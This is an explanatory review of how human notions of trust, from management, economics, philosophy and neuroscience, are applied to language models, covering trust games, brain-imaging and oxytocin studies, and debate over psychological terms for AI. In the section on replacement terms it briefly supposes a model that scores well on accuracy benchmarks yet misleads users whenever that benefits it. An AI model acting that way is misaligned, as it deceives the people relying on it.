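# Human concepts of trust applied to neural networks: the evidence and its limits

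## What trust means, and what it means to say it of a neural network

Trust is a relation in which one party depends on another at some risk. Psychologists, economists, management scholars and philosophers study it among people, using different definitions and tests. Researchers have recently applied these definitions and tests to neural networks, mainly language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They report that a model "trusts" a loan applicant, a partner in a money game or a source of information. Whether such a report is right depends partly on what "trust" means, and scholars disagree about that even for people.

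### Trust and reliance among people

Work on language models often borrows a definition of trust from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something that matters to oneself, whether or not one can monitor or control them. The party who trusts is the trustor, and the party trusted is the trustee. Being vulnerable means having something important to lose. Trust is the willingness itself, and a risky act, such as lending money or admitting a mistake, may follow from it. The definition covers only trustees whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition, which seems to exclude bridges and thermostats.

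Cooperation and predictability can look like trust without being trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager will punish the colleague for any harm to her. Her behaviour looks trusting, but she runs no risk. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, and that is why nobody will risk bringing him any. Both examples come from Mayer and colleagues, and both are a problem for any test that infers trust from behaviour, whether a person or a neural network takes it.

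Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee. Mayer and colleagues divided it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a firm may trust an engineer to do an analysis but not to deal with an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do the trustor good for reasons other than profit. Integrity means that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable, so most trustors would not credit it to someone who consistently puts profit above everything else. A trustee can have some of these qualities without the others. A mentor may be able and honest but have no attachment to a young employee who is deciding whether to confess an error, while a kind mentor who does not know how the company works may harm the employee's career. Trustors also differ in what Mayer and colleagues call propensity, a general readiness to trust before knowing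 anything about the other party.

Mayer and colleagues treat trust as one attitude. *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995) divides it into two kinds and tests the division on 194 managers and professionals. Cognition-based trust rests on beliefs about a colleague's reliability and competence, and affect-based trust rests on care and emotional bonds. The measurement of affect-based trust is disputed. According to Psych Safety's online summary of McAllister's paper, Legood and colleagues concluded from a 2023 meta-analysis that researchers should stop using his definitions and scales for affect-based trust, because they do not adequately separate feeling from belief. Cognition-based trust is at least easy to test in a language model, because an experimenter can vary what a text says about a person's record and see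 whether the model's answer changes. It is much harder to say what a test of affect-based trust would look like.

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone describe trust as a mental state that arises from the trustor's beliefs about the trustee's competence, willingness and predictability, in light of the trustor's goals, according to the summary in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026). Their account is well suited to simulation because a programmer can store each belief as a number and update it when new information arrives.

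Philosophers mostly focus on how trust differs from reliance. To rely on something is to plan on its behaving in a certain way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, an alarm clock that fails to ring may disappoint the person relying on it but does not betray her. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that someone who trusts can feel betrayed, or at least let down, while someone who merely relies can only feel disappointed. She explained that people who trust count on the other's goodwill, and not just on habit or self-interest. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers have ignored the milder phrase "let down" and treat openness to betrayal as the mark of trust, which is a stricter condition than Baier's.

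The goodwill account has well-known difficulties. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, and a con artist relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Some theorists don't distinguish trust from reliance. On what the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, to trust people is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, and to rely on them accordingly. Critics object to equating the two, but this is by far the easiest account for a machine to satisfy.

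### The trust game and the dictator game

Economists prefer a measure with money at stake. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published the standard one in 1995 as the "investment game", though nearly everyone now calls it the trust game. Two players who never learn each other's identity start with $10 each. The first decides how much to send to the second, and the experimenter triples that amount. The second then decides how much, if any, to send back. They play only once, so neither can build a reputation or take revenge.

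Suppose the first player sends $5. The second receives $15 and holds $25, while the first has $5 left. If the second returns $7, they finish with $12 and $18, and both have gained. If the second returns nothing, they finish with $5 and $25. A second player who cared only about money would return nothing, and a first player who foresaw this would send nothing.

People played differently in the original experiment, which EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* summarises. Of the 32 first players, 30 sent something, and the average was $5.16. Those who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, but first players overall lost an average of about $0.50. Of the 28 second players whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve gave back a dollar or nothing, and another twelve gave back more than their partner had sent.

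In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) collected 162 replications of the game, with more than 23,000 participants. First players sent 50% of their money on average, and second players, in the 137 games with usable data, returned 37% of what they had available. In *The determinants of trust*, Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) ran the game with 7,236 people in representative samples from six rich countries and found that players sent 60% and returned 34%. These are the usual human baselines for a model's play, but Johnson and Mislin also found that the amount people send depends on whether the partner is real or simulated and whether every player is sure to be paid.

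The amount sent in a trust game can also reflect generosity. Because the experimenter triples the money, a player can give the other person $3 at a cost of $1, and may do so while expecting nothing back. The dictator game controls for this. Its second player cannot return anything, so the first player's transfer cannot be a bet on the other's response. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) reviews experiments that used both games. In one by James Cox, first players sent $5.97 in the trust game and $3.63 in a dictator game with the same tripling. Generosity could therefore account for about three fifths of the amount sent in the trust game, and the remaining $2.34 is a better estimate of trust. Ananish Chaudhuri and Lata Gangadharan found a larger gap, $4.33 against roughly $1.35. In their data, the gap increased with how much a player expected to get back, as it should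 if it measures trust.

Generosity was also a strong influence in the six-country samples. Participants gave away 43% of their money in a version of the dictator game without tripling. The amount they gave explained 12.5% of the variation in what they sent in the trust game, while the return they expected explained 6.6%. Most of the variation remained unexplained.

Sending money also differs from ordinary gambling, though experiments disagree about the direction. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser found that people wanted better odds before depending on another person than before taking a lottery with the same payoffs for themselves, and called this reluctance "betrayal aversion". Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning found the reverse. When they offered people a 46% chance of a good outcome, 54% took the risk on a person and only 29% took the equivalent lottery. Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi conclude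 from such results that a variant of the game without its social side may well measure something else.

The wording of the instructions also matters. In one experiment, players trusted more when the instructions called the other players "partners" instead of "opponents". Scores in the trust game also correlate only weakly with answers to the standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted. The correlation was 0.13 across the samples of Kovacs and colleagues, and some earlier studies found none. A person's score in the game is therefore fairly limited evidence of how much that person trusts in general, and there is no reason to expect a model's score to be broader evidence.

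### Language models, layers and activations

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the program's output fits the training examples. A language model is a neural network trained in this way to predict text. It uses the words so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. To produce a reply, the program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and runs again. Developers usually train the model further so that it replies as a helpful assistant would.

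The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of stages called layers. Each layer takes the lists from the layer below, mixes in information from earlier tokens and passes new lists up. These intermediate numbers are called activations. GPT-J-6B, an older open model that Debnath and colleagues examined, has 28 layers, each with 4,096 numbers per token, or about 115,000 numbers for one short word.

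A model's weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next, while its activations depend on the text. A claim that a model "represents" trust is normally about its activations, for instance that they differ systematically between stories in which one person trusts another and stories in which she does not. Researchers can record every activation and change any of them while the model runs, which no brain scanner allows.

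### Trustor, judge and trustee

A model acts as a trustor when its output determines how much to depend on somebody. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, give the example of a bank that asks a model how much to lend an applicant. A larger sum implies more trust in the applicant, even if nobody asked the model for a trust score. They call this "emulated trust", meaning trust that one can infer from the output. The example does not fit the definition of Mayer and colleagues well, because they define the trustor as the party with something to lose, and here the bank would bear the loss.

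Other studies use the model to judge trust between people. Debnath and colleagues fed GPT-J-6B one-line stories about two software engineers and compared its activations for stories with and without trust between them. A model could tell such stories apart perfectly without trusting anyone, much as a reader can recognise jealousy in a novel without being jealous.

Finally, a model is a trustee when a person decides whether to follow its advice or hand it a task. Research on people's trust in machines is extensive, and most talk of "trustworthy AI" concerns this role. The trustor here is human, so psychological terms apply to it in their ordinary sense. Whether a network itself trusts is a question about models as trustors. Studies of models as judges offer indirect evidence by showing what concept of trust a network has.

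### Four strengths of claim

If a model plays first in the trust game and sends half of its money, researchers could draw conclusions that differ greatly in strength.

The most modest claim is the behavioural one, that the model acts as trusting people do. For example, it might send about as much as people do in the trust game, and clearly more than it gives away in the dictator game. The evidence is the model's output, compared with that of people under the same instructions and controls. Even solid evidence of this kind can leave open why the model acts as it does. Inferring trust from behaviour can fail even for people, as the employee who cooperates under her manager's protection shows. Lerman and Dover add that language models call for special care because similar outputs need not come from similar knowledge or reasoning. A model may simply reproduce patterns from texts about trust,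 including the published experiments, and more rounds of the same game will not rule this out.

A stronger, functional claim is that the model has an internal state that does the job trust does in a person. In people, signs of competence and honesty raise trust, a broken promise lowers it, and the resulting level of trust affects many decisions. The corresponding claim about a model might be that a single state rises when a user proves honest, and that this leads the model both to accept more of the user's statements and to recommend a larger loan to that user. Consistent shifts across such different tasks are evidence for this claim. Stronger evidence comes from changing the state directly and checking whether those behaviours change together while others, such as generosity, do not. Finding a pattern in the activations is not enough, since it may have no effect on the model's behaviour.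 Debnath and colleagues conclude that language models encode "socio-cognitive constructs" in their activations. This is a claim about representation, and a functional claim would also require showing what the encoded pattern does.

Two systems can do the same job by different means, as a quartz watch and a pendulum clock both keep time. A mechanistic claim about trust is that a network and a human brain do the same job by similar means. For example, a researcher might claim that a network estimates a partner's competence and intentions separately, combines the estimates, and revises them after a betrayal, through steps that match those in a human brain. To support this, the researcher has to trace the steps inside the network, test them by intervention, and compare them with a reasonably firm account of the human process, so the claim can be no more secure than that account.

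The full-sense claim is that a network trusts as a person does. A model that trusts a user in this sense accepts a real risk, for example, and a user who lies to it betrays it. Experiments are relevant to this claim but can't settle it alone, because the answer also depends on which account of trust is correct. On a risk-assessment view, a system may already qualify if it relies on someone because it judges the risk of doing so to be low, and the full-sense claim then adds little to the functional one. Castelfranchi and Falcone's account requires beliefs and goals. For Mayer and colleagues, the model would need something of its own to lose, and for Baier, it would have to be the kind of thing that others can let down. Whether any current network meets these last conditions is disputed.

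## What brain studies of human trust have shown

A mechanistic claim requires comparing neural networks with humans, and neuroscience provides the evidence about humans. Most of that evidence comes from people who played a version of the trust game in a brain scanner. The rest comes mainly from patients with brain damage and experiments with the hormone oxytocin.

The usual technique is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When neurons in a region become more active, blood flow to that region changes, and the scanner detects the resulting change in blood oxygen a few seconds later. Because the signal means little on its own, researchers compare it between two conditions and look for regions where the difference is larger than chance would produce. The strength of a finding about trust therefore depends on how well the comparison isolates trust.

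### Human partners and computer partners

One way to isolate the social part of trust is to replace the partner with a computer. In *A functional imaging study of cooperation in two-person reciprocal exchange*, McCabe, Houser and colleagues (2001) had people play trust games for cash, sometimes with a person and sometimes with a computer. Players knew that the computer moved at random with fixed odds, so they still faced a gamble but had no one's thinking to work out. In seven players who consistently tried to cooperate with the human partner, parts of the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead, were more active with the human than with the computer. Five other players did not cooperate, and their brain activity did not differ significantly between the two partners.

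McCabe and colleagues had predicted a role for this area because earlier evidence tied it to reasoning about other people's thoughts. But twelve people is a very small sample, and the researchers grouped them as cooperators or noncooperators by how they happened to play. Finding a significant difference in the group of seven but not in the group of five does not establish that the two groups differ.

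Later experiments had similar results. *Are women better mindreaders?* reported that medial frontal areas were more active when people played a human than when they played a computer, and that no activity related to mind-reading was greater with the computer. Tomlin and colleagues (2006) recorded both players' brain activity during a repeated exchange of money. Activity along the cingulate cortex, a strip near the brain's midline, followed one pattern for "me" and another for "not me", and the pattern disappeared when there was no partner to respond.

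One weakness of the computer control is that people also behave differently towards computers. *The Prisoner's Dilemma paradigm provides a neurobiological framework for the social decision cascade* reports cooperation rates of about 46% with partners presented as human and 34% with computers. Some of the difference in brain activity may therefore come from people's different choices. A stricter control keeps the choices and payoffs of the trust game but uses a random device to determine the outcome. Oxytocin researchers made this control well known, and others have since run it on language models.

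### Learning a partner's reputation

King-Casas, Tomlin and colleagues (2005), in *Getting to Know You*, studied how trust develops between two people. They scanned both players' brains at the same time as each of 48 pairs played ten rounds of the trust game. In each round, the first player (the investor) could send the second (the trustee) up to 20 units of money.

The best predictor of what a trustee did next was a quantity that King-Casas and colleagues call reciprocity, which is the change in the share the investor sent minus the trustee's preceding change in the share repaid. If a trustee repays 10 percentage points less than before and the investor still sends 10 points more, reciprocity is +20 points, meaning the investor has been generous. If the trustee repays more and the investor responds by sending less, reciprocity is negative. Trustees tended to raise their repayments after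 positive reciprocity and lower them after negative reciprocity, with a correlation of 0.56.

In the trustee's brain, only the head of the caudate nucleus responded more strongly to generous moves than to mean ones. The caudate is part of the striatum, a deep structure involved in learning from rewards. Its response was also larger when the trustee was about to raise the repayment than to lower it, and King-Casas and colleagues named this difference the "intention to trust". In rounds 3 and 4 it peaked about ten seconds after the investor's decision appeared on the screen. By rounds 7 and 8 it peaked about four seconds before the decision appeared, as if the trustees had come to expect it. In a separate test without scanning, 21 trustees became better at guessing the next investment over the same rounds.

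The shift in timing resembles a classic result about dopamine neurons. These neurons fire when an animal unexpectedly receives juice, but after a light has preceded the juice many times, they fire at the light instead. The usual explanation is that they signal a reward prediction error, the gap between the reward expected and the reward received. King-Casas and colleagues suggest that an investor's generosity works like the juice. The researchers could not explain why the response moved to the moment just before the investor's decision appeared, even though other events in the round also predicted the decision.

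King-Casas and colleagues used "intention to trust" for a signal in the trustee's brain that precedes a repayment. Most researchers count repayment as a sign of trustworthiness, not trust. King-Casas and colleagues chose the name because, over ten rounds, a trustee who repays generously also risks getting nothing back from the investor. The signal does not show whether an investor trusts anyone.

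Wardle, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2013), in *The Caudate Signals Bad Reputation during Trust Decisions*, studied the person deciding whether to trust. The 29 adults in their analysis played repeatedly with three partners. On each trial, a participant could keep 10 units or invest them and receive either 20 or nothing. Participants believed they were seeing the recorded choices of earlier players, but the experimenters had scripted the partners to return money 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. By about the sixth encounter with each partner, participants were investing more with those who returned money more often.

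The caudate was more active when participants faced the 50% and 25% partners than when they faced the 75% partner. In the earlier experiment, it was more active when the partner was more generous. Wardle and colleagues suggest that the caudate plays different roles at different stages of the exchange. This is plausible, since their participants were deciding whether to trust, while the earlier trustees were deciding whether to repay. In the neighbouring ventral striatum, the effect of reputation also depended on timing. Phan, Sripada and colleagues (2010), in *Reputation for reciprocity engages the brain reward center*, analysed the same participants at the moment they learned the outcome, and found that this region responded most to repayment by the fairest partner. Wardle and colleagues found no such effect there when participants were making their decision.

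The caudate response may simply reflect learning how much each partner paid on average, which participants could also have learned about three slot machines. Investing with the best partner returned 15 units on average and investing with the worst returned 5, while keeping the money left participants with 10. Wardle and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the caudate response is specific to people. They had included a computer that paid out half the time, but they left it out of the analysis because participants knew its odds from the start and it could not acquire a reputation.

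### The amygdala and untrustworthy faces

The amygdala, a small structure deep in each side of the brain, responds to threats, among other things. Earlier imaging studies, including one by Joel Winston and colleagues in 2002, had found that it reacts to faces that look untrustworthy. Wardle and colleagues therefore expected it to respond to the unfair partner in their experiment, but they found no such response. They tested only 29 people, so this null result is weak evidence either way. They had also covered the partners' faces with coloured ovals, and the amygdala may matter more when people can see an expression.

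Judging whether a stranger's face looks trustworthy is also different from trusting that stranger. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and a participant who rates a face usually loses nothing if the rating is wrong.

Studies of brain damage can show more than scans because they reveal what changes when a region stops working. *Toward a Model of Interpersonal Trust Drawn from Neuroscience, Psychology, and Economics* (Krueger and Meyer-Lindenberg, 2019) reports that patients with damage to the amygdala trust more than other people. This fits the idea that the amygdala helps warn people of betrayal. Damage to the anterior insula, a fold of cortex involved in unpleasant feelings, leads to misplaced trust. Damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex also raises trust, and damage to any of these three regions does not eliminate it.

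### Separating trust from risk

A recent experiment shows that trust is still hard to isolate. In *Objective Risk in Trust Decisions Under Varying Social Distance*, Chen, Zhao and Wu (2026) analysed brain scans from 20 students, after excluding three others who moved their heads too much. On each of 160 trials, a participant could take 10 points for certain or trust a partner. Participants who trusted received 20 points if the partner shared and a die roll succeeded, and nothing otherwise. The stated chance of a successful roll was 5/6 in the low-risk condition and 1/2 in the high-risk condition. The partner came either from the participant's own university or from another one in the same city.

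Participants chose to trust 70% of the time at low risk and 29% at high risk. The partner's university made no significant difference to their choices or brain activity. Parts of the temporal lobe and nearby areas were more active at high risk. The insula was more active when participants refused to trust than when they agreed.

The drop from 70% to 29% is weak evidence of a change in trust in the partner. In the high-risk condition, the die gave even odds, so trusting a perfectly honest partner would have earned 10 points on average, no more than refusing. In practice, trusting earned an average of 8 points at high risk and 15 at low risk. Anyone who wanted points therefore had good reason to refuse at high risk, whatever they thought of the partner. Chen and colleagues say their task cannot separate trust from a general response to risk and value. They also warn against treating the missing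 effect of social distance as evidence that closeness does not matter, since a university badge is a weak cue.

### Trust without a trust area

Krueger and Meyer-Lindenberg combined the scattered findings in a single model. Their definition of trust is close to that of Mayer and colleagues. In their model, a person deciding whether to trust weighs an anticipated reward against the risk of betrayal, and the conflict between them creates uncertainty. The person can reduce this uncertainty by reasoning strategically (for instance, noting that the partner stands to gain from continued cooperation) or by judging the partner's character and intentions.

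The model assigns this work to four large networks of brain regions.

| Network | Some of its regions | Role in a decision to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Ventral striatum, caudate, ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Anticipating a gain and learning from repayment |
| Salience | Amygdala, anterior insula, dorsal anterior cingulate cortex | Responding to the threat of betrayal |
| Central-executive | Dorsolateral and ventrolateral prefrontal cortex | Controlling behaviour and adapting strategy to the situation |
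| Default-mode | Temporoparietal junction, dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | Inferring the partner's intentions and character |

All four networks are domain-general, meaning that people also use them for tasks unrelated to trust. The model contains no region dedicated to trust. Instead, the way the networks combine is specific to trust, and the balance between them changes as a relationship develops. With a stranger, the threat of betrayal dominates. As the players gain experience of each other, strategy and judgements of character take over, and in an established relationship the anticipation of reward matters most. One piece of evidence for this is that activity shifts from the insula to the ventral striatum when researchers move from single-round to repeated games.

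Another review, *The Neural Basis of and a Common Neural Circuitry in Different Types* (Luo, 2018), also describes overlapping brain circuits for trust, charitable giving, fairness and the punishment of cheats. The review *Neural correlates of economic game playing* (Krueger, Grafman and McCabe, 2008) reported that players who trust and players who reciprocate use partly the same brain systems, with some further processing specific to each role.

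The four-network model is a synthesis published as an opinion article. It was fitted to existing results, many from small samples, and no single experiment has tested the whole model. The article also cautions that the trust game covers only one, economic kind of trust between two people, and that findings from it may not extend to families or institutions. The four-network model is therefore a reasonable starting point for comparing a language model with "the brain's trust mechanism", but the steps it describes are not settled.

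### The oxytocin experiments

Scans can show that brain activity accompanies trust, but to find out what causes trust, researchers have to intervene. The most famous attempt used oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in childbirth and breastfeeding. Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues published it in 2005 as *Oxytocin Increases Trust in Humans*. As McCullough (2013) recounts in *The Trouble with Oxytocin, Part I*, they randomly assigned 58 healthy men to oxytocin or a placebo. The men took their dose as a nasal spray and then played the trust game, and those on oxytocin sent more money.

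To test whether oxytocin had only made the men more willing to take risks, Kosfeld and colleagues gave other men the same choices but replaced the trustee with a random mechanism that copied the real trustees' pattern of repayment. The financial risk was the same, but nobody could betray the player. Oxytocin made no difference in this version, which suggested that it affected trust in people and not willingness to take risks.

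The random mechanism controls well for risk but poorly for generosity, because it also removes the person who would benefit from the money. A drug that made men more generous could produce the same pattern. Kosfeld and colleagues argued against this explanation because oxytocin did not make trustees repay more.

Dozens of researchers pursued the idea that oxytocin promotes trust, with mixed results. Critics objected to small samples, hypotheses that researchers formed after seeing their data, and methods too varied to compare, as the University of Zurich acknowledges in its history of the dispute. In 2019, Krueger and Meyer-Lindenberg still described oxytocin as promoting trust, but added that it can also cause distrust and that studies of natural oxytocin levels and of genes have had conflicting results.

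Defenders of the original finding had a reason to discount the failures. Kosfeld's players had met before the game, while many later experimenters kept theirs anonymous, and a hormone that acts on social cues might have no effect without them. Fehr joined Declerck, Boone and colleagues to test this argument in *Oxytocin and Trust* (2020), a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the hypotheses and methods before anyone collected data. The team recruited 677 men in Germany and Belgium and gave half of them oxytocin and half a salt-water spray. Some of the men sat in private cubicles throughout. Others first spent time around a table in groups of eight, as in the original experiment, and then played with someone from the group.

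Declerck and colleagues had predicted that oxytocin would raise trust more among men who had met beforehand, but it had no effect on them. The team suspects that the contact backfired, because men who had sat together reported feeling less connected than men who had stayed apart. In the anonymous condition, oxytocin seemed to increase trust among men who had scored low on a trust questionnaire two weeks earlier. The team had not predicted this result and advised caution about it.

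Kroll, Schruers and colleagues then ran their own registered replication with 211 participants, reported in *Absence of a Meaningful Effect of Intranasal Oxytocin on Trusting Behavior*. They found no evidence that oxytocin increased trust or that its effect depended on how trusting a person was to begin with. Since a null result may only mean that a study was too small, they also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect larger than a chosen limit. The test was inconclusive on their own data, but it ruled out effects above the limit when they added 321 participants from the study by Declerck and colleagues, for a total of 532.

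The plan that Kroll and colleagues submitted for review set the limit at 0.33 standard deviations in either direction. One referee, in reviews published with the plan's acceptance (Espinosa 2023, *Does oxytocin enhance pro-social behaviors?*), called this relatively large because the median effect in meta-analyses of oxytocin studies is only 0.14. The pooled data therefore count against a moderate general effect but do not rule out a small one. Kroll and colleagues conclude that any such effect is too small to interest most laboratories.

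In August 2026 Fehr and his collaborators replied with new data in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* (Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 359 men who had scored low on trust, registered their hypothesis in advance and kept the players completely anonymous. Men on oxytocin trusted their partners with about 15% more money. When the researchers added 219 low-trust men from an earlier sample, the increase was 16.9%. They no longer defend a general effect of oxytocin on trust, and according to Moneycab's *Oxytocin stärkt das Vertrauen selektiv*, the new results count against one.

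This is the best evidence so far that oxytocin affects trust at all. The figure from the 359 new men deserves more weight than the pooled one, because the hypothesis appears to have come from the earlier sample. The result still conflicts with the finding of Kroll and colleagues that baseline trust makes no difference. The setting may explain this, since their plan had participants talk in small groups before playing. If so, the new effect is quite unlike the one from 2005, which was found in players who had met and had not been selected for low trust. Nobody has shown that the effect extends to women, and its mechanism is unknown. Fehr guesses, according to the University of Zurich, that oxytocin strengthens the expectation that others will cooperate or weakens the fear of being cheated.

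### Reverse inference

Imaging experiments establish how often a region is active when a given mental process takes place. Researchers and journalists often want to argue in the other direction. They see activity in the insula, for example, and conclude that the person feared betrayal. Russell Poldrack analysed this kind of argument, reverse inference, in an influential paper in 2006. Its strength depends on how often the region is active when the process is absent, which can be worked out with Bayes' rule:

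P(fear | activity) = P(activity | fear) × P(fear) ÷ P(activity)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 decisions, people fear betrayal in 200. The insula is active in 160 of those 200 (80%) and in 320 of the other 800 (40%), for reasons such as pain or disgust. Fear of betrayal is therefore present in only 160 of the 480 decisions with insula activity, or 33%. Insula activity raises the probability of fear from 20% to 33%, but an observer who infers fear from it will still be wrong two times out of three.

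If the insula were active in only 5% of the other decisions, there would be 40 false alarms instead of 320, and the probability would rise to 80%. But the insula is much less selective than that. The studies in Luo's review found activity there when people felt pain, watched others in pain or received unfair offers.

A well-chosen task also helps, because it changes the starting probability. If people feared betrayal in half of the decisions in some game, the original rates of 80% and 40% would give a probability of 67%. Controls that replace the human partner with a computer or a random device can rule out particular alternatives, such as ordinary risk, but only those they were designed for. Chen and colleagues had no such control, so they could not call the activations they found a sign of trust.

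The same calculation applies to a language model. If a pattern of activations appears in 80% of stories about trust but also in 40% of stories about friendship, luck or money, finding it in a new text is weak evidence that the model is processing trust.

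## The dispute over psychological words for machines

Some scholars think researchers should not say that a language model trusts anyone, or should say it only with heavy qualification. Others reply that refusing to use psychological words can be as much of a mistake as using them too freely. The two sides mostly agree about how networks work, but disagree about what researchers can justifiably say about them.

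In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models have become more common. They describe anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to technology, as an automatic response that even technical experts have. They consider the terms often useful but argue that the assumptions behind them can narrow research. One such assumption is that researchers should evaluate models on tests designed for humans, as they do with the trust game.

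### The case against free use

Critics of psychological language make several different arguments. Applied to trust, they combine into one:

1. When people say that a person trusts someone, they imply a good deal, for instance that the person has something at stake and expects the other to act well.
2. Experiments on a model usually establish something much narrower, such as the amount it sends in a game.
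3. People who read that a model "trusts" tend to infer the wider meaning, whatever definition the researchers gave.
4. Researchers who use the word without qualification therefore lead people to believe more than the evidence supports.

Psychological words may also mislead the researchers who use them. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticised "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers gave to parts of their programs. The names described what the programmers hoped the code would do, and made it easy to believe that it did. According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026), McDermott proposed using a meaningless name such as G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that the code implemented some part of understanding.

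McDermott's rule can also be applied to trust. A researcher who finds a pattern of activations that separates stories about trust from stories about distrust would call it "direction 34" instead of the "trust direction", and list what she knows about it. She might know that activity along it differs between the two sets of stories, and that changing it alters how much money the model recommends lending. If that list persuades a sceptic, she can justifiably call it the trust direction. The rule takes almost no effort to follow, and it still allows the conclusion that the model has something like trust.

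Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, are concerned about "rich" psychological concepts such as perception, agency and theory of mind, which have long and contested histories in the study of humans and animals. They see less risk in "memory" and "learning". "Memory" has separate histories in computing and psychology, so people are unlikely to confuse the two senses, and "learning" is broad enough to cover both people and machines. Trust is not one of their examples of a rich concept, but it fits the description, since scholars disagree about what it is even in people.

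Theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and wishes to others, is an example of what can go wrong. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have it. Researchers soon realised that an animal could pass the tests by following a rule about behaviour, such as "others go to the container where they saw the food put", without attributing any thoughts. Psychologists then spent decades devising tests to separate the two explanations. In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network on the movements of simple agents in a grid world, and it passed traditional theory-of-mind tests. Psychologists would call what the network did behaviour reading. Shevlin and Halina still count the project as a success, because it showed that behaviour reading is enough to pass those tests.

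A model could pass a test of trust by following a rule such as "send half to a stranger and more to anyone who has repaid". Researchers who apply the word "trust" to models should therefore use the same controls as economists and neuroscientists, such as the dictator game and the random device.

Shevlin and Halina also warn that rich terms often carry moral implications. Trust is a clear case, because it is wrong to lie to someone who trusts you. If a model trusts its users, an experimenter who deceives it may be betraying it. A researcher who says that a model trusts may mean only that it sent $5, without intending to raise this moral question.

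Finally, psychological words may hide ways in which a model's processes differ from human ones. A model might give weight to a statement because of its format, regardless of who made it, and calling this "trust" would make the role of format harder to notice. Shevlin and Halina suggest that new terms may sometimes describe artificial systems better.

Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, add that the borrowing goes both ways. AI researchers took words such as "neuron" and "attention" from the sciences of the mind, while psychologists and neuroscientists took "encoding" and "information processing" from computing. The borrowed words can change meaning completely. In psychology, "attention" means prioritising signals that matter for what one is doing, whereas in a language model it means calculating how much each word in the text should contribute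 to processing another.

Neuroscience and AI research borrow each other's terms, which is a particular problem for the mechanistic claim about trust. Neuroscientists already describe human trust in computational terms. King-Casas and colleagues, for example, likened the caudate's response to a reward prediction error. If AI researchers then call a network's updating "trust", the human and the machine will seem alike partly because of the shared vocabulary.

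Borrowing has also produced good science. LaCroix and colleagues, severe critics of AI terminology, give the example of reinforcement learning. Behaviourist psychology influenced algorithms that improve a prediction by using its error, and neuroscientists later used these algorithms to explain the activity of dopamine neurons. In that case, experimenters could test the mathematics that accompanied the shared terms. A study that applies the word "trust" to a network needs something similar, such as a prediction of how much one broken promise should reduce the next loan.

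Floridi and Nobre do not expect anyone to reform the language by decree, but they hope that meanings will adjust as knowledge improves. The meaning of "alcohol" changed in this way. It comes from an Arabic word for a fine metallic powder that people used as eyeliner. "Trust" may acquire a technical sense too, but until then researchers have to define the word in each study.

### Glosslighting and "trustworthy AI"

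LaCroix and colleagues argue that defining a psychological word technically is not enough. They coined "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting", for using a technically redefined word in a way that still evokes its everyday meaning. Speakers benefit from the everyday meaning and can retreat to the technical definition when someone objects. One of their examples is an influential paper on prompting models to write out intermediate steps. The paper's title states that the method elicits reasoning, although the text leaves open whether the network is "actually" reasoning.

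Researchers could do the same with trust by defining it as the share of money sent in a game, claiming in a paper's title that language models trust each other, and referring critics to the definition. LaCroix and colleagues hold researchers responsible for foreseeable misunderstandings even when they intend no deception, and deny that quotation marks or a footnote remove that responsibility. By that standard, the quotation marks around "Trust" in the title of Lerman and Dover's paper are not sufficient. Their term "emulated trust" is better because it explicitly marks a difference.

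The strength of the objection depends on the audience. Making Science Public's *Polysemy, power and ethics in AI discourse* observes that double meanings are harmless, and often funny, between people who know both meanings, but cause trouble when only the speaker knows both. LaCroix and colleagues accept that a metaphor can be useful among specialists and still mislead other people. Their argument therefore applies more strongly to a press release about trusting machines than to a technical paper.

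Their proposed replacements have problems too. In their list of literal translations, the entry for "trustworthiness" refers the reader to "honesty", which is translated as "reliability under specific benchmarks". This loses a distinction that Mayer and colleagues considered essential. A model could score well on every benchmark of accuracy and still mislead users whenever it gained by doing so, and "reliability" is a poor word for what it would lack. The entry for "introspection" says that a model does not access its own internal states and only produces text resembling a description of them. Experiments could show that to be false, so the translation assumes the answer to an empirical question, which is the reverse of the mistake McDermott described.

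Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, challenges the phrase "trustworthy AI", which the European Union's expert group on AI, the OECD and Microsoft have used. She argues that trustworthiness in the strict sense includes not just reliability but also qualities such as honesty, benevolence or respect for moral norms. She then asks what could justify official bodies in applying the term to AI.

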